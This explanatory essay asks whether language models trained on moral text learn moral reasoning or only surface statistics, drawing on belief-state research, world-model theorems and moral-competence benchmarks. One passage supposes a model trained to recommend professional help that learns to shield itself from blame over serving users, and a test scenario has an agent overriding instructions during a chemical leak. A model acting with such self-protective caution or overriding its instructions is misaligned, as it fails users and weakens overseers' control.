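# Does Imitating Moral Reasoning Text Produce Moral Reasoning or Only Its Surface Statistics?

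## What the question asks

A large language model is a computer program that continues text. Developers make one by training a neural network on a large body of writing, mostly from the web. Much of that writing records people judging one another, in places such as advice columns, court reports, novels and the comments on news stories. The resulting models can produce fluent text about right and wrong. Joshua May, a philosopher at the University of Alabama at Birmingham, told the university's news site, UAB Reporter (2026), that in recent studies many ordinary people preferred an AI's ethical reasoning to human reasoning, even to that of the Ethicist column in the *New York Times*.

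A language model's fluency in moral argument could have two quite different explanations. The model might work out its verdict from the facts that matter morally, such as who got hurt and who agreed to what. Or it might rely on surface statistics, meaning patterns in how words occur together. A program can use these patterns without keeping track of what the words are about. Researchers disagree about which explanation is closer to the truth, partly because they ask different questions in similar words.

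### Predicting the next token

Training begins with a guessing game, which Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, a widely used textbook, set out in detail. The text comes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position the model receives the text so far and assigns a probability to every token that might follow. The training program then looks up the token that did follow and computes a penalty, called the loss:

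loss = −log p(actual next token)

Suppose a model is being trained by next-token prediction on a passage that begins "He lied to his sister about her money, and that was", and the next word is "wrong". The model's loss is 0.69 if it gave "wrong" a probability of 0.5, and 3.0 if it gave it 0.05 (using natural logarithms). The training program averages the losses over a batch of text, adjusts the network's weights slightly to reduce the average, and moves on to the next batch.

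The formula doesn't refer to morality or truth. If writers follow some passage with "wrong" seven times in ten and with "fine" the other three, a model gets the lowest average loss by assigning them probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3, whoever is right. The ideal predictor therefore matches how often people write each continuation, including the mistaken ones. In Jurafsky and Martin's examples, a model can learn some arithmetic from "The square root of 4 is 2" and can learn to associate professors with men from many sentences like "The professor said that he". The same loss teaches both, and the worry about moral text is that a model's verdicts might be more like the association between professors and men than like the arithmetic.

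Today's models are also more than imitators of web text, because developers follow the first stage with post-training. In instruction tuning, the model is still imitating, using the same loss to learn to reproduce curated examples of good responses. In the reinforcement stage that follows, people label one of two responses as better, and training makes the model more likely to produce the preferred kind. Jurafsky and Martin also list reinforcement learning aimed at reasoning among the current methods. In their course slides *Post-training*, Mueller and Gao (2026) describe reinforcement as learning through experience, in contrast to copying training data. Some post-training deals with ethics directly. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has trained models on chats in which the model advises users about ethical dilemmas, and on stories about AI systems behaving admirably.

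So a finding about pure imitation may not hold for a model that people can use. But the question still applies after reinforcement, because training rewards a good answer whether the process that produced it tracks the morally relevant facts or merely the phrases that raters like.

### Outputs, facts and steps

A language model that reads about the man who lied to his sister could resemble a person with sound moral judgment in three ways. It could condemn what the person condemns and offer similar reasons. It could also keep track of the same facts in its internal activity, including that the sister now believes something false and stands to lose by it. And it could take the same steps from facts to verdict, so that the deception and the likely loss produce the condemnation.

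A system can do some of these things without the rest. A very large table of questions and good answers would match the person's outputs without tracking any facts. A network could also register the deception but base its verdict on something else, such as the tone of the question.

Whether language models give good moral answers is a question about outputs. Most ethics benchmarks have measured these, and Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar warn in *Beyond Verdicts* that existing evaluations may be inadequate for assessing the moral reasoning that real use demands. Whether models "know what matters" is usually a question about facts. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) cites some evidence on this from work that decoded moral foundations (broad categories from psychology, such as care and loyalty) from a model's internal activations, though it adds that such representations can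 be brittle and biased. How models reach their decisions is a question about steps, which the benchmark paper *MOREBENCH* (2025) addresses. *Reasoning or Rhetoric?* (2026) also addresses it by examining how the moral explanations that models write relate to the processes behind their outputs, although a written explanation is itself an output.

The popular question "Is it reasoning or just predicting?" is confused, because prediction is the task the model is trained to do, and reasoning would be one way of doing it. The sensible contrast is between reasoning and some simpler way of predicting equally well.

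In *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, Zhu and Lazar (2026) divide moral reasoning more finely, into four abilities: identifying the relevant facts, converting them into moral considerations, weighing considerations that conflict, and recommending an action that fits the weighing. The first two belong mostly with facts, the last two with steps. Their results show why it is useful to measure these abilities separately. They had models write marking schemes for a good moral analysis of each of 100 dilemmas, and compared these with schemes by professional philosophers. The schemes from the small model LLaMA 3.1 8B covered 86.2% of the philosophers' content, but its ordinary answers to the same dilemmas scored only 53.5%.

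Zhu and Lazar take this as a sign that earlier tests failed to draw out what models know, and they point out that a good answer need not mention every consideration. That seems fair. But an even smaller model, LLaMA 3.2 3B, covered 81.2%, close to the 83.6% covered by the far larger Gemini 2.5 Pro, which suggests that listing considerations is the easy part. Listing them also doesn't show whether any of them affect the model's verdict.

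### Performance and competence

Moral performance means giving morally acceptable outputs, and moral competence means giving them because of the morally relevant considerations. As May puts it in UAB Reporter, "You can perform well but not understand." In a 2026 *Nature* paper, he and his co-authors, who include researchers at Google DeepMind, argue that current tests establish performance at most. One obstacle to establishing competence is the facsimile problem, the difficulty of telling moral reasoning from an imitation with the same outputs.

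The terms "competence" and "performance" come from linguistics. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) recounts how Noam Chomsky separated competence, a speaker's underlying knowledge of a language, from performance, the use of that knowledge on a given occasion. Competence often explains performance in people, but researchers worry that a language model's good performance may have some other explanation.

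*Discerning What Matters* (Kilov, Hendy and colleagues, 2025) defines moral competence more loosely, as the ability to act in accordance with moral principles. Read literally, this definition would include a model that acts well for irrelevant reasons, although the paper also criticizes other researchers for testing verdicts at the expense of reasoning. The stricter definition is the useful one here because the dispute is about why a model acts as it does.

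The "because" is a claim about function, meaning which features of a case affect the verdict and how. It leaves open whether a model is conscious. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* similarly distinguishes moral competence from moral agency, the capacity to act for moral reasons and bear responsibility for one's conduct. A model could be very good at working out who wronged whom without being conscious, and all the blame for its errors could fall on the people who deployed it. In *Claude's Constitution*, Anthropic's statement of the character it intends for its models, Askell and Carlsmith treat consciousness and moral status as unresolved, and the example of the sister and her money doesn't depend on resolving either.

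### Two rules for judging a lie

A toy example shows why good answers do little to settle the question. Rule A condemns any sentence that contains the word "lie" or a form of it, such as "lied" or "lying". Only whole words count, so "believe" doesn't match. Rule B condemns a sentence if it describes one person wrongfully deceiving another. Suppose that the man in the third sentence below knows the money is safe, and that everyone at the table in the fourth expects bluffing.

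| Sentence | Rule A | Rule B |
|---|---|---|
| He lied to his sister about her money. | wrong | wrong |
| He helped his sister count her money. | fine | fine |
| He let her believe her money was gone. | fine | wrong |
| He lied about his hand in a card game. | wrong | fine |

Rule A is a heuristic, a rule that gives right answers on common cases without computing what makes them right. Suppose we train a model on text with many cases like the first two and none like the last two. Suppose also that a model following either rule gives that rule's verdict a probability of 0.9. On every training case, both rules give the verdict that comes next in the text, so both have a loss of −log 0.9, or about 0.105. Their average losses would stay equal even after a million more examples of the same kind, so the data can't determine which rule the model learns. That depends on the model's inductive bias,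 meaning the kind of rule a learner tends to adopt when several fit the data, and rule A is much easier to compute.

Real text does include card games and misleading silences, but how much they help depends on how often they appear. When the two rules give different verdicts and rule B is right, a model using rule A gives the actual word a probability of 0.1, for a loss of 2.303, compared with 0.105 under rule B. If such cases make up one verdict in ten, rule A adds an average of 0.22 to the loss per verdict, which is a strong push toward something better. If they make up one in a thousand, it adds 0.0022. That push is a hundred times weaker, and it has to compete with everything else the network could improve.

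The "something better" could also be rule A with an exception for sentences that mention cards, rather than rule B. That exception fits the fourth sentence but fails on a man who lies about his roll in liar's dice, a game without cards in which everyone expects bluffing.

No current model uses a rule as crude as rule A, and any of them would get the card game right. But the same problem arises with heuristics that have thousands of exceptions, where it is much harder to spot. It also arises in post-training. Askell and Carlsmith consider a model trained to recommend professional help whenever a user raises an emotional topic, even when that isn't in the user's interest. The developer may have meant to teach caution, but the model might learn to care more about protecting itself from blame than about the user, since the training examples fit both lessons equally well.

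A benchmark built from familiar cases can't distinguish the rules any better than the training data can. Kilov and colleagues complain that researchers rely too heavily on prepackaged scenarios with the moral features explicitly highlighted, and rule A would look excellent on such scenarios. Telling the rules apart requires distribution shift, which means testing a model on cases that differ from those it was trained on. A small shift can be enough. In *Exploring the Limits of Large Language Models*, Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues (2025) slightly reworded 30 moral scenarios from earlier research and found that the models' ratings then agreed significantly less with people's, though the size of the drop varied from model to model.

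### Testing for the difference

Researchers can produce such shifts on purpose. An invariance test changes the wording of a case but none of the morally relevant facts, so the verdict should stay the same. For example, a test could replace "He lied to his sister about her money" with "He told his sister something about her money that he knew to be false". Rule B still classifies the act as wrong, but Rule A no longer does.

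A sensitivity test changes a morally relevant fact but little of the wording, and the verdict should change too. If the man lies to his sister about her surprise party instead of her money, rule B permits the lie, but rule A still forbids it. The surprise party is May's example. He contrasts it with the day of the week, which should make no difference to whether deceit is acceptable.

Neither invariance tests nor sensitivity tests are much use alone. A model that condemns every sentence will pass every invariance test, and a model that changes its verdict at the slightest edit will pass many sensitivity tests.

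Someone still has to say which facts are relevant. The toy example partly avoided this problem by using the word "wrongfully" in Rule B, which leaves most of the moral difficulty in deciding what counts as wrongful. People disagree about white lies, undercover police, and what a doctor may keep from a frightened patient. Libert, Prinzhorn and Henselmans (2026), in *Moral Competence Before Moral Content*, offer a partial way around this. They require a model's verdicts to hold steady while the morally relevant features of a situation stay the same and to respond when those features change, but they don't say which verdict is correct in a real dilemma. In one of their scenarios, an AI agent must decide whether to intervene in a chemical leak against its instructions. The researchers raise the harm in steps, from a contained breach to the poisoning of a wildlife reserve and a nearby school.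 A model may intervene throughout, never, or from some threshold onward, but it may not switch back and forth as the harm grows, because no sensible view of harm would produce that pattern.

All of these tests measure outputs, so they give only indirect evidence of the steps that produced them. If a verdict flips when only the wording changes, the wording affected that verdict, but the facts may have too (framing also sways people). A model that passes a hundred tests might still have exceptions that the tests didn't cover. To learn about the steps directly, researchers have to look inside the network or interfere with it.

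### Three views

On the first view, training pushes a model toward something like rule B, because predicting text well enough requires modeling whatever produced it, which for moral text includes people thinking about moral cases. Part of the argument concerns belief states, which are summaries of the past that contain everything useful for predicting what comes next.

On the second view, imitation produces moral talk without moral reasoning. *Language Model Moral Competence*, a literature review that mostly covers models from 2022 to 2025, describes models as having learned what defensible conclusions sound like "without the processes that generate those conclusions in humans".

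On the third view, a model learns many partial rules, some close to rule A and others close to rule B, and its moral competence is a matter of degree.

The view that imitation produces moral reasoning and the view that it produces only surface statistics differ first about training, specifically about how often a shortcut predicts ordinary text badly enough for training to remove it. They also differ about what happens inside the network. If the first view is right, the network should represent who deceived whom, and altering that representation should change the verdict. On the second view, such a representation may exist, but the verdict should depend on the wording. The views also differ about post-training, because examples of good conduct could strengthen the model's grasp of the relevant facts or only teach it more approved phrases.

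The three views differ most clearly on unfamiliar cases. On the first view, a model should be able to handle a kind of deception that nobody has written about, provided it can follow what happened. On the second, it should fail when the usual words suggest the wrong judgment. On the third, its errors should increase gradually as cases get further from the ones that shaped its partial rules.

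## First view: good prediction requires modeling what produced the text

The best-known argument for this view uses a detective novel. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI and its chief scientist at the time, made it in March 2023, the day after the company released GPT-4, in a conversation with Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker NVIDIA. Alan Thompson published the transcript as *OpenAI Chief Scientist Dr Ilya Sutskever* (2023). Sutskever described a novel with a complicated plot, many characters and scattered clues. On the last page, the detective gathers everyone to reveal the culprit, and the next word is the culprit's name. Sutskever claimed that a program can't keep getting better at predicting that word without understanding more of the book.

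Suppose the novel has ten suspects and the loss is measured in bits (base-2 logarithms), so that a word given probability 0.5 has a loss of one bit. If the program gives each suspect the same probability, the loss on the culprit's name is 3.32 bits. If it has followed the clues and gives the culprit 0.9, the loss is 0.15 bits. A program that has only learned the habits of the genre, such as the innocence of the obvious suspect, might give the culprit 0.3, for a loss of 1.74 bits. That is half of the possible reduction, achieved without following the clues. The view depends on the claim that such shortcuts stop reducing the loss well before it reaches its minimum, and that from then on only following the plot helps.

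Sutskever argues from compression. With a suitable code, a program can store a text in about as many bits as its total loss in predicting that text, so a better predictor can make smaller files. A year of arrival times for a train that runs every twelve minutes can be stored as a first arrival and an interval, which takes far less space than the full list. To shrink a file that far, one has to find what produced it. In the same way, he told Huang, a network that compresses text very well learns "some representation of the process that produced the text". This is usually called the generating process. For a novel it includes the plot and the novelist, and for an advice column it includes the columnist's opinions about lying.

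His evidence was an early OpenAI experiment. Researchers trained a small network only to predict the next character of Amazon reviews, and found a single unit inside it that tracked whether the review was favorable. This result supports the argument, but it is modest evidence where ethics is concerned, because reviewers' wording reveals their opinion. The unit could be doing little more than counting positive and negative words.

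Eliezer Yudkowsky (2023), in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, disputed the assumption that a program trained on human text can only become as capable as the people who wrote it. He argued that predicting text is harder than producing it. Someone making up nonsense words can say anything, but it is much harder for a program to predict the fourth word from the first three. Similarly, to predict a person's mistakes, the program has to model the person well enough to foresee which ones they will make. Yudkowsky compared the predictor to an actress who plays an error-prone character without being error-prone herself.

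*GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* argues, as Sutskever does, that a good predictor has to model the thinking behind the text. But it also concludes that it would be surprising if such systems ended up thinking the way humans do, since their task is different and harder. This matters a lot for moral text, because a network could use a process that has little in common with a columnist's reasoning to predict that the columnist will condemn a lie. A pollster can likewise predict how a county will vote without sharing its politics or deciding the way its voters do.

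### The moral version

Neither man was writing about ethics in particular, though Sutskever came close when he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, also in March 2023, that statistics about people come from people's thoughts, feelings and ideas. He said, "All of those could be deduced from next-token prediction." A written moral verdict also comes from somebody's thoughts and feelings, so the argument should cover it.

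A program that predicts an advice columnist's answers will keep getting letters with new combinations of facts. Suppose twenty yes-or-no facts can matter to the answer, such as whether anyone got hurt, whether they agreed to the risk, and whether somebody had made a promise. These facts can combine in 1,048,576 ways. A program that memorizes verdicts needs an entry for each combination, most of which won't appear in its training data. A program that gives each fact a weight and adds up the weights needs only twenty numbers and a threshold. Real columnists don't judge by simple addition, but as long as their method is more compact than a giant table, a program can predict their answers better by learning that method.

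A program that predicts text also has to predict the reasons writers give. After "It was wrong because she", the likely next words depend on what she lost and what she had been told. A program that has kept track of these facts will predict the words better than one that has only detected an accusing tone.

All this would teach a network how writers judge, including cruel and careless ones. Holders of the view can accept that, because a network has to model many different people's judgments to predict the whole web, and post-training can then settle which of those judgments the network expresses. Sutskever told Huang that this later stage doesn't teach the network new knowledge but communicates "what it is that we want it to be". If he is right, the ability to follow a moral case comes almost entirely from prediction, and post-training only puts it to use.

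### What an author's record is worth

An example shows what prediction rewards and what it does not. Suppose half of all authors are strict and call a lie that saves a life wrong with probability 0.9, while the other half are lenient and call it wrong with probability 0.2. Each author judges several such lies, and the predictor sees the verdicts one at a time.

A predictor that ignores history can do no better than the overall average, 0.55. Its cost is 0.993 bits per verdict, barely better than tossing a coin. Now let it use one earlier verdict by the same author. Out of 100 authors, 45 strict ones and 10 lenient ones will have said "wrong", so an author who said it is strict with probability 45/55, or 0.818. The predictor should then expect another "wrong" with probability 0.818 × 0.9 + 0.182 × 0.2, which is 0.773. The same arithmetic covers other records:

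| Author's record so far | Probability that the author is strict | Probability that the next verdict is "wrong" |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0.500 | 0.550 |
| "wrong" | 0.818 | 0.773 |
| "not wrong" | 0.111 | 0.278 |
| one of each, in either order | 0.360 | 0.452 |
| "wrong" twice | 0.953 | 0.867 |

Conditioning on one earlier verdict lowers the average loss from 0.993 to 0.809 bits. A network can therefore reduce its training loss by inferring which kind of author wrote the text, even though no one specifies that there are two kinds.

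A longer record brings diminishing returns. Once the predictor has identified an author as strict or lenient with near certainty, its average loss is 0.595 bits, and more history will not lower it. The remaining loss comes from whatever makes a strict author excuse one lie in ten and a lenient author condemn one in five. The predictor can't anticipate these exceptions because it has so far sorted the authors without learning anything about how they think.

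Suppose lenient authors condemn a life-saving lie exactly when the liar also made money from it, which happens in one case in five. A predictor that tracks who profited has zero loss on lenient authors, and its average loss drops to 0.234 bits. Now a predictor can lower its loss by tracking something that resembles the author's reasoning. But if stories in which the liar profits nearly always contain the word "paid", a predictor that only checks for that word gets nearly the same reduction.

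### Belief states

The middle column of the table is an example of a belief state. Write *x*₁, …, *x*ₜ for the tokens so far and *b*ₜ for some summary computed from them. The summary is a belief state if

P(all future tokens | *b*ₜ) = P(all future tokens | *x*₁, …, *x*ₜ)

Someone who has the summary can forecast everything that follows as well as someone who has the full record. Statisticians call such a summary a sufficient statistic. In the example, the summary can be a single number, the probability that the author is strict. It keeps everything in the record that helps predict what the author will write next but discards the order of the verdicts, so "wrong" followed by "not wrong" leads to the same 0.360 as the reverse.

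An optimal predictor must distinguish any two histories that lead to different futures. The probability of a continuation is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so the losses add up, and a program with the lowest possible loss on every next token also has the lowest possible loss on the entire future. If such a program were in the same internal state after two histories with different futures, it would make identical forecasts for both as long as the same tokens followed, and at some point one of those forecasts would be wrong. The difference may take a long time to appear. If a story mentions on page 3 that the nephew knew about the will, that detail may not affect the next sentence, about the weather, but it affects the family's opinion of him on page 90.

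Training on the next token alone can, in principle, teach a program about the distant future. A small experiment shows why the record of earlier inputs matters. In *One-Step Next-Latent Prediction Is Not a World Model* (2026), Wang, Cai and Hong trained networks on a point moving around a circle, showing them only one of its coordinates. With the current reading alone, the squared error sixteen steps ahead was 0.778. With the last eight readings it was 0.056, although training scored only the prediction one step ahead. The earlier readings helped because they reveal which way the point is moving, which the current reading alone doesn't.

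In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) tested whether small transformers, the kind of network behind today's language models, form belief states. They made their own data so that they would know exactly what process generated it. One process, called Mess3, is a random machine with three hidden states that emits the letters A, B and C. An observer who sees only the letters can at best assign a probability to each hidden state. Because the three probabilities add up to one, they can be plotted as a point in a triangle. For this machine, the points that an ideal observer passes through form a fractal.

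The researchers trained a transformer only on the letters. They then took the 64 numbers that the network computes at its last layer and used linear regression to find the two-dimensional view of them that best matched the ideal observer's probabilities. The fractal appeared in that view. It emerged gradually during training, and it still appeared when they fitted the regression on a fifth of the data and checked it on the rest. It collapsed when they shuffled which belief state went with which input, so the regression alone hadn't produced it.

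A harder process gives more telling evidence. It emits two random bits and then a third bit that is 1 if the first two differ and 0 if they match. An ideal observer of this process has 36 belief states, many of which give the same forecast for the next bit and differ only in their forecasts for later bits. The trained network kept these states apart, even though it could have merged them without losing accuracy on the next bit. Distances between its internal representations closely followed the distances between belief states (R² = 0.95, where 1 is a perfect match) but only loosely followed those between next-bit forecasts (R² = 0.31).

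Shai and colleagues suggest that the different users represented in a realistic training set act like separate sources, and that a model has to infer from context both which source it is reading and what state that source is in. A model trained on text by strict and lenient authors faces a small version of this task.

These results are far from showing that language models reason morally, though. The processes had three to five hidden states and two or three tokens, while language models use more than 50,000 tokens, and the belief states of natural language would have more dimensions than the network has room for. If a language model represents these states at all, it must compress them, and nobody knows in advance what information would be lost. Shai and colleagues also showed only that the belief states can be read off the networks, and didn't test whether the networks update their beliefs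 by anything like the ideal calculation.

### What the theorems guarantee

The argument that an optimal predictor must distinguish between different histories assumes that the program carries only its internal summary forward. Transformers don't meet this assumption, because they can also access the original text at any point through a mechanism called attention.

Hu, Ahn and colleagues (2024) prove in *The Belief State Transformer*, using a very small example, that perfect next-token prediction doesn't guarantee a belief state in the final vector from which a network makes its prediction. Suppose the data consist of only two sequences, ACA and BCB, which appear equally often. The second letter is always C, so the network may produce exactly the same final vector after A as after B and still predict C with certainty. It can then predict the third letter by looking back at the first and copying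 it. Its loss is the lowest possible at every step, yet the vector it computed after the first letter isn't a belief state, because it can't distinguish the two futures.

This is compatible with the experiments with hidden machines. In the process with the 36 belief states, Shai and colleagues found the pattern only when they combined all the layers, and not in the last layer or any other single one. The theorem means we can't infer from good prediction that a model has formed a tidy internal summary such as "this author is strict". A transformer may never form one and may instead go back to the earlier verdicts each time it needs them, working out only as much as the next word requires.

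In *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models*, Teoh, Tomar and colleagues (2025) argue that a network that can look up anything in its past has no need to compress that past into a compact state with consistent rules for updating it. They blame this for shortcuts that fit the training data but generalize poorly. As a remedy, Hu and colleagues train the network to predict backward from the end of a passage as well as forward from the beginning, while Teoh and colleagues train it to predict its own next internal state. Each group proves that a network that met its enlarged objective perfectly would have belief states. This is the guarantee the first view needs, but it depends on additions to the loss that ordinary next-token training lacks.

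A result about agents seems more favorable to this view. Richens, Abel and colleagues prove in *General agents contain world models* (2025) that any agent able to reach a wide enough range of goals must have learned a model of its environment. They define a world model as an estimate of the probability that a given action in a given state leads to each possible next state.

The proof works by offering the agent choices. Imagine a robot and a sticky button that opens a door with some unknown probability *P*. Tell the robot that it may start by turning left, in which case it succeeds if the door opens at most *k* times in a long run of presses, or by turning right, in which case it succeeds if the door opens more than *k* times. A competent robot picks whichever is likelier. Raise *k* until the robot changes its mind, and the switching point reveals roughly how often the robot's behavior implies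 that the door will open. Nobody has to look inside the robot. If the agent handles goals of up to *n* steps and always has at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance of success, the error in the estimate of *P* is at most

√( 2*P*(1 − *P*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − δ)) )

When *P* = 0.5 and the agent is perfect, goals of 51 steps determine the probability to within 0.1, and goals of 5,001 steps determine it to within 0.01. Richens and colleagues prove that no such recovery is possible for agents that pursue only immediate results.

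The assumptions are strong. The environment must have finitely many states, each reachable from every other, with probabilities that never change, and the agent must see the state fully and act without randomness. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removes the last two requirements, provided that δ is below one half. Cifuentes notes that the extended result needs goals that refer to the real, possibly hidden states of the world. If the goals refer only to what the agent observes, an agent may be optimal and know nothing about the underlying world.

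The theorem does not apply to text prediction. The training loss compares the model's predictions with the observed tokens, not with the situation those tokens describe. During pretraining, the model also does not pursue goals or choose actions that change what it reads next. The theorem fits better with the agents that developers now build on language models, which carry out long and varied tasks, though no real work environment is finite and unchanging as the theorem requires.

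Even where the argument applies, it shows only that an agent has factual information, not that the agent makes moral judgments. An agent that can cause the sister to trust her brother, or not to trust him, must have information about how she reacts to what he tells her, but a con artist needs the same information.

### From the best predictor to a trained one

Everything so far concerns ideal predictors, or tiny networks that come close to ideal. A commenter on *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* pointed out that you can know what the loss function favors and still know very little about what the trained system will do. Yudkowsky replied to critics that he had only meant to rebut the idea that training on human text caps a system at human ability. That is a fair defense of his post, but it means his argument doesn't support Sutskever's stronger claim about what networks do learn.

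One problem is that different programs can have the same outputs. Shai and colleagues mention a transformer with hand-chosen weights that solves the two-random-bits process perfectly, though the belief states don't appear in it as a linear pattern. Their trained networks did have the pattern, but this was a discovery about training that couldn't have been deduced from optimality. Teoh and colleagues give the example of Ptolemy's astronomy, which accurately predicted the view from Earth while implying that the Moon was sometimes twice as close as at other times. Moral text has the same problem, as the two rules for judging a lie showed. Two optimal programs could give different verdicts on a case that no one would write about, and their optimality wouldn't determine which verdict is right.

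Training may also fail to reach the optimum. Yudkowsky's own examples include lists on the web that give the product of two primes followed by the primes. A perfect predictor would have to factor the product, and he grants that GPT obviously won't do so for large primes. Factoring would lower the loss, just as following the plot of a novel does, but the network doesn't learn to factor such large numbers.

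Factoring is hard for everyone, so failure on a puzzle that people find easy is more worrying. Hu and colleagues trained transformers on such a puzzle, called "star graphs", in which several paths lead outward from a center. Each example lists the connections, names the center and a goal at the end of one path, and then spells out the route. Only the first step takes any thought, because after that each point has a single way onward. During training the network always sees the correct earlier steps, so it quickly learns to copy the next point along whatever path it is on, which removes nearly all the loss. Only the first step is left to learn. The researchers prove that learning it at that stage is at least as hard as learning to tell whether a long string contains an odd or even number of ones, a task on which this kind of training is known to get stuck. Given eight million examples, the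 ordinary next-token transformers still chose a path at random, even though transformers can represent the solution.

Moral writing has a somewhat similar structure. Once a columnist has written "I'm afraid you owe her an apology", most of the remaining paragraphs follow from that sentence, and a network can predict them well by elaborating on a verdict it didn't have to reach. The judgment is concentrated in a few words near the point where the columnist turns to the verdict. The comparison is loose, because moral verdicts allow partial success and odd-or-even puzzles don't, so a network that notices only the harm will still do better than chance. But it shows that a network can have a low average loss on moral text and still grasp the deciding step poorly.

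Those few deciding words also make up a tiny share of the loss. Suppose that one token in 100,000 is a verdict on which real moral understanding would save half a bit compared with a good shortcut. The average gain is 0.5 / 100,000, or 0.000005 bits per token. Sutskever's detective novel example shows clearly that understanding lowers the loss, but it obscures how small the reduction is. If the novel is 100,000 tokens long, solving the crime saves 3.17 bits on the name, or about 0.00003 bits per token.

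Defenders of the view can reasonably reply that small gains add up. Over ten trillion tokens, a gain of 0.000005 bits per token comes to 50 million bits. A serviceable set of rules about lying surely takes fewer bits to write down, so by the standard of compression the network ought to learn them. But training doesn't involve this calculation. It adjusts the weights batch by batch, and in a batch of a million tokens only about ten would help the network learn the rules.

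Their better answer is that the same understanding helps predict many kinds of text. Keeping track of who deceived whom helps predict thrillers, court reports, family emails and gossip, so training favors learning it even before the network is trained on any explicit verdict. People who have been wronged also complain, sue and stop answering the phone, and these reactions show up in text. This seems right, and it is probably the strongest consideration in the view's favor. But it gives more reason to expect a network to model the facts of a case than the step from those facts to a particular judgment. The facts affect almost everything that happens next in a story, while that step affects much less of it, especially when the considerations conflict and people react in different ways.

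Sutskever has become more cautious about what training achieves. In a November 2025 interview that Patel published as *Ilya Sutskever*, he still described the training data as "the whole world as projected by people onto text". But he also said that models "generalize dramatically worse than people", and called this fundamental. He said a model's mistake might occur because the training data supported that point less well. A network that had recovered the process that generated the text would depend much less on how well the data supported each point.

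### When prediction does force the issue

The argument holds if three conditions are met. The text must contain evidence that distinguishes the real process from its imitations. Simpler rules must fail often enough, and increase the loss enough when they do, for training to replace them. Training must also be able to get from the simpler rule to the better one, and the star-graph results show that it can fail to do so even when the network has the capacity for the better rule. Concluding that the network contains a compact summary, rather than a lookup procedure, requires more, such as the extra objectives of Hu and colleagues or direct evidence from inside the network.

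Board games and simulated orbits come close to meeting these conditions, because every move or position depends on a small set of rules, and researchers have used both to test what networks learn. In ordinary prose, the facts of a story meet them fairly well, and so does the kind of author, whose opinions affect every paragraph. It is less clear whether verdicts on common wrongs do, because the right rule and a crude one often give the same verdict. A dilemma of a kind that nobody has written about contributes nothing to the training loss, so a network will handle it well only if what it learned from other cases extends to it.

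## Second view: imitation copies moral talk without the reasoning

Skeptics can accept that predicting text well sometimes requires modeling what produced it, and still doubt that this is true of moral text. They think a model learns how people talk when they make moral judgments, including what a thoughtful writer mentions and in what tone, and that this is enough to write a convincing verdict without reasoning about the case.

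The most developed recent version of this worry is the facsimile problem, from *A roadmap for evaluating moral competence in large language models*, a *Nature* paper by Julia Haas of Google DeepMind, May and others. In *Measuring AI Accountability Through Argumentation Analysis*, Henselmans, Prinzhorn and Libert (2026) restate the problem, which is that a language model's architecture doesn't guarantee that the process behind a moral answer has the same structure as the reasoning the answer appears to reflect.

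Some programs do have such a guarantee. If a tax program prints "no deduction, because income exceeds the limit", a programmer wrote a rule comparing income with the limit, and the program applied it. A transformer's architecture fixes only general operations, such as combining information from earlier tokens. Training sets the weights, which determine what those operations compute. No component is designed to work out who got hurt, and the same architecture could hold either rule A or rule B from the lying example.

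The reasons a model prints don't guarantee that it reached its verdict by moral reasoning. Suppose a model answers "Wrong, because she trusted him with her savings". It selected "Wrong" before it predicted "because", and it predicted the rest from the prompt and its own verdict. If it had begun with "Fine", it would probably have gone on to give reasons for that. The stated reason may draw on the same internal information as the verdict, or it may just be the text that usually comes next. *Do large language models rank moral values?* (Wasson, Song and colleagues, 2026) points out that nothing in next-token prediction requires a model to answer moral questions by weighing the values at stake.

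An exam result is better evidence of moral reasoning in a person than in a language model. A student quoted in *Moral evaluations*, a set of Stanford course slides by Moore and Gottlieb, wondered whether people could meet the standard that Haas and her co-authors set for models. That's a fair question, but an ethics student can't have read most of what has been published about the exam questions. May told UAB Reporter that language models have essentially memorized the internet, including the standard moral test questions and the commentary on them.

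### Why acceptable answers can't settle the matter

People aren't very good at telling a model's justifications from a person's. In *A moral Turing test*, participants read justifications for moral and other choices and identified the source more often than chance, but less than 75% of the time. Typos and response length influenced their guesses, so they were partly detecting style.

A model can also give answers that each look reasonable but are inconsistent with each other. Wasson and colleagues imagine a model choosing among military targets that differ only in their side effects. It judges that traumatizing onlookers is worse than destroying an ally's tanks, that destroying the tanks is worse than destroying a religious site, and that destroying the site is worse than traumatizing the onlookers. Each judgment might come with a sensible justification, but no ranking of the three side effects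 is consistent with all three judgments.

Wasson and colleagues then gave five models choices between pairs of moral violations, in twelve sets per model. In 36 of the 60 sets, the model's choices matched a single ranking at least half the time for every pair. Only 8 sets met a threshold of nine times in ten. But when the researchers averaged each model's choices over its twelve sets, four of the five models seemed to share almost the same ranking, with physical harm as the worst violation and disloyalty as the mildest. Most people in an earlier study had put the same two at the top and bottom. No individual set had produced the averaged ranking, so a benchmark that reported only averages would have shown a moral hierarchy that these models never applied. However, the experiment measured only the first token of each answer, with reasoning switched off, and models that can think before answering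 might do better.

### Tests designed to make imitation fail

Haas and her co-authors propose adversarial tests, which look for cases where an imitation would fail. The questions should be new, so that a model can't have read the answers, and they should make it hard to guess what the questioner wants to hear. Testers should also repeat each scenario in different formats. The paper cites research in which models gave opposite answers to identical questions when the format changed between multiple choice and a brief open response.

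In one example, Moore and Gottlieb compare two cases in which a man helps his infertile son and the son's wife have a child, who is therefore a genetic half-sibling of its legal father. In the first, the man insists on sex with the wife and asks her to hide it from her husband. In the second, he donates sperm through a licensed clinic with everyone's consent. A model that condemns anything resembling incest will condemn both.

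One weakness of the pair as a test of reasoning is that the acceptable version contains the words "licensed", "consent" and "disclosure", so a model that judges by tone will also get it right. A harder version would keep the clinic and the paperwork but have the man forge his son's signature, so that the wording would still suggest approval even though the act was wrong.

In *Nature*, Haas and her co-authors also suggest pressing a model to abandon an appropriate answer, to see whether it gives in just to please. Henselmans and colleagues object that this requires testers to know the appropriate answer, which they don't in a real dilemma. Haas and her co-authors would call a model morally competent to the degree that it answers adversarial questions while citing the relevant considerations. This standard seems too generous if merely mentioning those considerations is enough to meet it.

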